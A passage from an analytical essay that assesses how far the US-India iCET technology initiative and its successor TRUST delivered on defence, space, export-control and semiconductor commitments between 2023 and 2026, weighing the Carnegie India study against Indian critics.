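The possible co-production of "land warfare systems" was vaguer. The governments named no weapon in June 2024 and used the same words in January 2025. A month later, Trump and Modi announced plans to buy and co-produce Javelin anti-tank missiles and Stryker armoured vehicles in India. Curtis and colleagues report that India agreed in late 2025 to buy Javelins and precision-guided artillery rounds, but they mention no Indian production line. The two defence ministers also signed a ten-year framework in October 2025 that promised more cooperation on defence technology.

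### Astronauts, a radar satellite and the Moon

The space entries had better results, mainly because the agencies had already done much of the work. By June 2024 the governments had secured Axiom Space, an American company that organises private missions, as the carrier for the "first-ever joint effort" of astronauts from NASA and the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) at the International Space Station. The company's Axiom-4 flight launched on 25 June 2025 with Shubhanshu Shukla, an Indian Air Force pilot, and returned on 15 July. Shukla was the first Indian to visit the station, where he carried out experiments for ISRO.

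In June 2023 the governments had aimed to fly the mission in 2024, but it flew later. It was also less of a joint government mission than the wording suggests. India paid for Shukla's seat, and the commander, Peggy Whitson, was a former NASA astronaut who worked for Axiom. Still, Shukla gained experience that India needs for Gaganyaan, its own human spaceflight programme.

The completed framework for human spaceflight cooperation was only a basis for further agreements. One aim was to give Indian astronauts advanced training at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston. Chaudhuri and Bhandari could not establish the status of that training in October 2024. In January 2025, the two governments were still working towards the "imminent completion" of the agreements needed to begin it.

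The NASA-ISRO Synthetic Aperture Radar satellite, NISAR, was a much older project, agreed on in 2014. It carries one radar from each agency and maps nearly all of the Earth's land and ice twice every 12 days. Radar works through cloud and at night, and scientists can compare successive passes to detect small ground movements, such as those before a landslide or after an earthquake. The governments had expected a launch in 2024, but engineers found that the radar antenna needed more protection against temperature changes in orbit, and it was sent back to the United States for the work. Chaudhuri and Bhandari expected the launch to slip to early 2025.

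NISAR is one of the clearest successes among the fact sheet's commitments. India and the United States built the satellite together, and an Indian rocket finally launched it from Sriharikota on 30 July 2025. NASA published the first radar images that September, and the satellite began regular science operations in November.

Indian participation in the Lunar Gateway, a planned space station orbiting the Moon, was only ever a possibility, and by January 2025 the governments had replaced it with more modest ideas, such as demonstrations of spacecraft docking. The Trump administration proposed cancelling the station in May 2025, Congress gave it new funding that July, and in March 2026 NASA said it would pause the Gateway in its current form and concentrate on a base on the lunar surface.

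India could contribute to lunar missions in other ways, but American procurement rules limit its options. Chaudhuri and Bhandari describe a NASA programme, worth up to $2.6 billion through 2028, that pays companies to carry equipment to the Moon. Only American companies can be main contractors, so an Indian firm would have to supply one of them.

### The barriers to strategic trade

Many of these projects depended on the promise to address "long-standing barriers" to trade in strategic technology. The two governments pursued this mainly through the Strategic Trade Dialogue, which brought together the officials responsible for export controls in both countries. It first met in Washington on 6 June 2023. Foreign Secretary Vinay Kwatra led the Indian side, and Alan Estevez of the Commerce Department and Victoria Nuland of the State Department led the American side.

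Much of the practical work was explaining existing rules. Large Indian companies could hire lawyers in Washington, but start-ups often didn't know which licence they needed or how to apply for it. American officials held a workshop for about 50 companies in Bengaluru in April 2023, shortly before the dialogue began, and more than 100 companies and officials attended further sessions that December. Chaudhuri and Bhandari report that some Indian entrepreneurs then obtained licences in three to four months, instead of the usual year or more. They don't say how many, so these cases may have been exceptional.

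Indian business leaders and officials wanted more, a blanket waiver from ITAR, but American officials made it clear that this would not happen. In 2024 the United States instead created an exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom, its partners in the AUKUS submarine agreement, that did not include India.

Licence figures do not fully measure the barriers to US exports to India. Less than 0.5 per cent of these exports needed a licence under the EAR, according to Chaudhuri and Bhandari. The Commerce Department refused only about 1 per cent of applications from exporters worldwide, and the two researchers found a similar pattern for India. But the 0.5 per cent is a share of all trade, including fuel and other ordinary goods, and excludes military items under ITAR. It also excludes sales that companies never attempted because they expected trouble with a licence. Indian officials told Chaudhuri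 and Bhandari that the paperwork deterred some firms from applying.

India also made little use of an exception it already had. In 2018 the United States gave it the top tier of Strategic Trade Authorization, which lets exporters send many controlled items to close partners without an individual licence. Exports to India under this exception were only about $7.7 million in 2022, compared with $1.3 billion for other countries. Chaudhuri and Bhandari conclude that the gap "needs to be understood better". Companies may not know about the exception, may find its conditions too demanding, or may have little need for the goods it covers. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and only the second would clearly require changing the rules.

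In January 2025, during its last weeks, the Biden administration revised how the United States applies the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which governments restrict exports of missiles and related technology. The old policy had held back commercial space projects with India because rockets that launch satellites use much of the same technology. The new policy gave officials more room to approve exports case by case, but companies still needed licences.

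Sullivan also announced that the United States would remove Indian nuclear organisations from the Entity List, which names foreign bodies that face extra licence requirements. The Commerce Department removed three later that month, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear research laboratory. This was a real change, though the number of Indian entries had already fallen from about 300 in the late 1990s to fewer than ten in 2024.

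In February 2025 Trump and Modi were still only promising to review their arms transfer regulations, including ITAR, to make defence trade and the maintenance of American equipment easier. When Curtis and colleagues described the legal channels for high-end technology transfer in March 2026, they pointed to India's 2018 trade status and to security agreements from Trump's first term.

India's defence ties with Russia make a broad exemption harder to obtain. Some American officials told Chaudhuri and Bhandari that a "Russia problem" affected decisions about closer cooperation, while Indian officials wanted the Americans to name specific risks that the two countries could address. In February 2026, the same month as its interim trade deal with Washington, India approved the purchase of 288 more missiles for its Russian S-400 air defence system, at a cost of $1.1 billion.

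## How did observers rate implementation?

The most detailed assessment of iCET appeared in October 2024, four months after the New Delhi meeting. Chaudhuri and Bhandari of Carnegie India asked whether the initiative was delivering and concluded, in short, that it was. Several Indian commentators had already called it a mirage or a failure. They differed from the Carnegie researchers mainly over what should count as success. The researchers gave credit for investments, faster licences and new contacts between officials and companies. The critics wanted India to receive advanced American military technology, and it had received very little.

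### The Carnegie India study

Chaudhuri and Bhandari took the leaders' joint statement of June 2023 as their benchmark because it was the fullest record of the two governments' intentions, and used later fact sheets to follow progress. They also interviewed officials, executives and investors, and drew on two years of taking part in iCET meetings. They gave their verdicts in words rather than scores, and separated outcomes that readers could check against official promises from "momentum" in areas without clear outcomes. They admitted that readers could not test their judgements about momentum.

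They acknowledged that the benchmark is weak because officials have a political motive to "pad" such statements. They found nothing false in the texts, but a government can do well against a list that it has filled with nearly finished work. Because the benchmark is a 2023 statement, the study assesses iCET as a whole. Projects that first appeared in the June 2024 fact sheet had had only four months to show results.

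Semiconductors got the most favourable verdict. The main evidence was Micron's packaging plant, particularly how quickly the Indian government settled an advance agreement on the company's taxes. This took less than six months, while comparable agreements can take six years. Two American makers of chip-manufacturing equipment had also followed up on their promises. Lam Research expected to train about 2,800 Indian students in 2024, towards a target of 60,000 engineers, and Applied Materials had opened a centre meant to cut the testing of new equipment from as much as two years to six months. The researchers predicted that India would attract eight to ten packaging plants by 2026. The forecast has held up well, as the Indian government had approved nine by July 2026, although most of them have yet to prove commercially viable.

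The record on space was mixed. A senior official told the researchers that India would not have signed the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for exploring space, without iCET. The researchers, however, found it "less than clear" what the accords would do for India. The governments had finished their framework for human spaceflight, but the joint radar satellite was late. Export controls were "gradually delivering outcomes", mostly workshops and some quicker licences.

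The researchers judged implementation weakest in AI and biotechnology. In AI they had "not seen much happen" beyond meetings of officials and outside experts, and in biotechnology they found many separate activities but no structure to connect them. They gave defence only a limited assessment because two Carnegie colleagues had already written about INDUS-X at length.

They saw no reason to think the GE engine deal was off track, but that optimism looks weaker after two more years without a production contract. They also confused two GE engines, saying the F404 was the one to be jointly produced, when India had bought its F404s complete.

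The study left out telecommunications, critical minerals, clean energy and quantum computing. The fact sheet's sections on telecommunications and on clean energy and critical minerals alone contain 13 of its 40 entries, so the study's overall "yes" is based on at most about two-thirds of the agenda. It is hard to say which way this biased the result, because the omitted fields include both a clear success (the critical minerals memorandum) and a clear loss (the Open RAN grant).

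### Who deserves the credit?

Chaudhuri and Bhandari were unusually close to their subject, which they acknowledged by comparing their method to an anthropologist's "participant observation". Carnegie India hosts an annual technology summit with India's Ministry of External Affairs, which supports iCET, and the first large iCET roundtable took place at the summit in December 2022. A year later, the researchers convened a meeting on AI between American and Indian officials. They also published a proposal for a biotechnology programme modelled on INDUS-X shortly before the governments announced Bio-X.

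This access gave them information that an outsider would have struggled to get, such as how long start-ups waited for licences. But many of their most favourable claims come from unnamed officials and executives who wanted iCET to succeed, and readers cannot check them. The study isn't advocacy throughout, since it criticises the State Department's second chip assessment and is blunt about AI. Still, Chaudhuri had argued since 2023 that people should judge iCET as a framework rather than a deal. A framework is much harder to call a failure, because if one contract falls through, its supporters can point to the other streams of work.

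Crediting iCET with individual deals is a bigger problem. The researchers did not consider Micron's plant a direct result of iCET, but they counted it as a deliverable because they thought the initiative had improved the climate for technology deals. Other explanations are at least as good. India offered large subsidies, and Micron had a strong reason to expand outside China, where regulators had declared its products a security risk in May 2023. The researchers themselves thought Micron probably would not have come to India without the trouble between Washington and Beijing. iCET may have helped the Indian government move quickly, but close monitoring by the prime minister's office also helped.

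The case for iCET is stronger with the MQ-9B drones. India had been interested in them since at least 2016. By late 2023 the sale was before Congress, just as American officials were dealing with the alleged plot to kill Pannun. Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, let it proceed in February 2024 after what he called months of "painstaking discussions" with the administration. The obstacle was political and lay inside the US government, where a channel run by the White House could plausibly make a difference. The researchers acknowledged that nobody can test what would have happened without iCET. A similar argument applies to export licences, but much less to a company's decision about where to invest.

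Even some supporters were growing tired of the initiative. Chaudhuri and Bhandari reported talk of "iCET fatigue" among people who doubted that the two governments could deliver on such a broad agenda. Congressional staff were asking what more India could do for it. The researchers also worried that iCET depended on a few committed people, who would soon move on.

### The Indian critics

A week after the New Delhi meeting, the journalist SNM Abdi (2024) attacked the fact sheet in *Ajit Doval’s ICET Advocacy Is Ominously Opaque* for listing projects without "any substantive details whatsoever or timelines". Doval had just told business leaders that iCET had "achieved more than we could imagine". Abdi could not understand why a hard-headed security adviser would praise what Abdi considered an American attempt to deceive India.

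Abdi was largely right about the missing timelines, but more detailed commitments did not reliably produce better results. The research institute had a $90 million budget and a fixed term but has produced little, while the drone entry only welcomed "discussions" and led to a contract.

He also predicted that iCET would never give India anything worthwhile. The radar satellite and the flight of an Indian astronaut to the space station are evidence against this, although both involved civilian agencies and one project was a decade old. His narrower prediction, that the United States would not transfer its latest military technology, has been more accurate so far, since India has bought finished drones and has yet to secure the engine deal.

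Abdi also reported the view of Arun Prakash, a retired admiral, who called iCET a delusion because India wanted military technology from it and the United States wanted trade. India had bought $22 billion of American military equipment since 2002, and Prakash thought it should use its purchases of arms, aircraft and energy together as leverage to obtain technology. The Carnegie interviews partly support his diagnosis. Americans tended to ask whether India could help them compete with China, while Indians hoped for manufacturing and economic development. Countries with different aims can still strike a bargain, though. India also got a maintenance depot and work for local suppliers with its drone order, which is a small example of the leverage Prakash recommended.

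The other sceptic was Bharat Karnad, a security scholar in New Delhi, who had called iCET "stillborn". Abdi did not mention that this verdict was 16 months old. Karnad (2023) wrote *ICET — another stillborn Initiative, and GE 414 — a noose?* days after the launch, so he could not have been judging the fact sheet or its results. In the body of the article, he said only that iCET "may end up" as an acronym that delivered nothing of note.

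Karnad's argument about engines deserves more attention than his headline. He expected American export rules to give Washington a permanent excuse for delay, and warned that relying on the F414 would leave India's future fighters "hostage" to GE and the US government. He was wrong about the export rules, since the US cleared the engine within months. His warning about dependence now looks shrewd, given GE's reported demand for a much higher price. He wanted India to seek American help instead, on a fixed timetable, to finish its own Kaveri engine. That might have given India more control, but the Kaveri had yet to power a fighter, and the air force was already short of aircraft.

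### Owners, rules and the memory of DTTI

In July 2024, The Hindu published a more practical critique, *The innate limitations in executing iCET*, which IAS Score (2024) and Lukmaan IAS, two coaching services for India's civil service examinations, summarised. Its main argument was that American defence companies own the technology they develop and answer to investors, so an agreement between governments does not oblige them to share it. According to the article, the engine deal excluded knowledge of turbine disc metallurgy, and technology transfer on the drones was only 10 to 15 per cent, mostly for maintenance and assembly.

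Favourable Indian observers considered the same engine deal a breakthrough. In the same month Phanase (2024), in an article for the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies in New Delhi, praised its "impressive 80 percent technology transfer". The US government was willing to permit more than before. Chaudhuri and Bhandari cite press reports that the share had risen from 58 per cent a decade earlier, with eleven technologies newly on offer. But this permission did not settle the price. They too concluded that the governments had done their part and the rest was up to GE and HAL, a point on which iCET's critics and defenders largely agree.

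A further objection concerned limits on modifying American equipment. Indian forces have long practised *jugaad*, or improvised adaptation, for instance to keep French-designed helicopters flying above 14,000 feet on the Siachen glacier. In an article on the launch of iCET, The Wire explained that American agreements forbid such changes without the manufacturer's consent and participation for as long as the equipment is in service. Inspectors from a programme called Golden Sentry check equipment sold between governments. Israel, which put its own sensors and weapons on American F-16s, was reportedly the only country to have obtained an exception.

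Nothing in the record since 2024 answers this objection. The planned repair depots should let Indian technicians do more of the work at home, but repairing an aircraft to the manufacturer's instructions is very different from fitting it with an Indian radar or missile.

Most of the critics also saw iCET as a repeat of DTTI. Ashton Carter, then US deputy defense secretary, had launched that initiative in 2012 to reduce bureaucratic obstacles and help the two countries make weapons together. Its early projects were modest: hybrid power generators, protective clothing against chemical and biological agents, small hand-launched drones, and surveillance modules for transport aircraft. Indian companies showed little interest in the drones and modules, so the governments quietly dropped them. In 2016 the United States proposed joint work on a combat vehicle and a family of helicopters, but India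 had its own programmes for both. Working groups on jet engines and aircraft carriers met infrequently and achieved little.

The Wire's sources, mostly unnamed officers, blamed both sides, saying that India's defence ministry could not make decisions and that the Americans offered low-grade technology. One retired officer had taken part in failed talks on making Javelin anti-tank missiles in India, after which the army bought Israeli missiles. He expected iCET to lead only to the assembly of American equipment with some minor Indian parts.

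iCET's defenders reasonably point out that it had the backing of the two national security advisers, a much wider agenda and a role for private companies from the start, and that India had many more defence and space start-ups than in 2012. These differences explain why iCET did better than DTTI on space and investment, but it hasn't yet done better at the task DTTI was created for. Even India's later Javelin deal was, as far as is known, another purchase.

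### Did the partnership survive 2025?

In January 2025, the US and Indian governments presented iCET as a success, but their account mixes achievements with repeated promises, so it is of little use as an assessment. The change of US president two weeks later was a better test of the initiative.

Chaudhuri and Bhandari had said that Donald Trump might rename iCET because of its association with Biden and that tariffs could cause short-term difficulty, but that none of this looked like "a dealbreaker". iCET became TRUST within weeks of Trump's inauguration. TRUST kept most of iCET's subjects and put more emphasis on secure supply chains and removing obstacles to building AI infrastructure.

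The difficulty was much worse than they had expected. After four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Trump took credit for the ceasefire, though Indian officials denied he was responsible for it, and then received Pakistan's army chief at the White House. In August he raised tariffs on Indian exports to 50 per cent, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil. Talks on the sale of six more American P-8I maritime patrol aircraft stopped and resumed only after the interim trade deal of February 2026, which cut the tariff to 18 per cent.

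Curtis and colleagues nevertheless concluded in their March 2026 study that the technology partnership "remains intact". They cited the renewed defence framework, the two armies' annual exercise in September 2025, and the combined $67.5 billion that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had committed to AI and data centres in India.

That evidence shows that the relationship survived, but it says less about whether the governments kept their iCET promises, because cloud companies invest in India for the customers they expect and the engineers they can hire there. The study also reports that some Indian business leaders found it harder to engage their own government on private defence projects with American firms. It calls implementing TRUST during 2026 "critical", which implies that much of the framework had not been implemented a year after its launch. Curtis, like the Carnegie researchers, had been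 close to the process. She ran South Asia policy at the White House from 2017 to 2021, when the two countries signed several of the agreements that the study treats as the foundation of the partnership.

Shared worries about China may be the main reason the partnership held. The Observer Research Foundation's commentary *iCET*, from New Delhi, gave China as the "one reason" the initiative held promise. Depending on those worries could also make the partnership vulnerable. Curtis and colleagues found that the quarrel with Washington had pushed India to seek better relations with Beijing and to buy more from Europe and Russia.

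By 2026 American officials were putting much of their effort into Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to make supply chains for semiconductors and other technologies less dependent on China, and had invited India to join. Prokerala's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, as saying in June that India "has the potential to be a comprehensive partner". He linked the initiative to TRUST and said it could deepen cooperation on chip manufacturing and minerals processing. iCET had also covered both subjects, and Helberg was still describing them as opportunities.

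The wider relationship was recovering by then. Sergio Gor, the US ambassador, said only the "last one or 2 per cent" of a full trade agreement remained unsettled, according to *India-US Trade Deal Nears as AI, Defence Ties Strengthen* (2026). In September Gor launched a TRUST Fellowship, under which American researchers will spend 12 months on joint projects with Indian institutions in AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and biotechnology. Prokerala's *US Ambassador Sergio Gor launches TRUST Fellowship for collaboration on critical technologies* (2026) lists two Indian business figures, Kris Gopalakrishnan and Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, among its backers. The fellowship shows that the TRUST name was still in use and that TRUST had at least one working programme, though a far smaller one than the research institute at the top of Sullivan and Doval's list.
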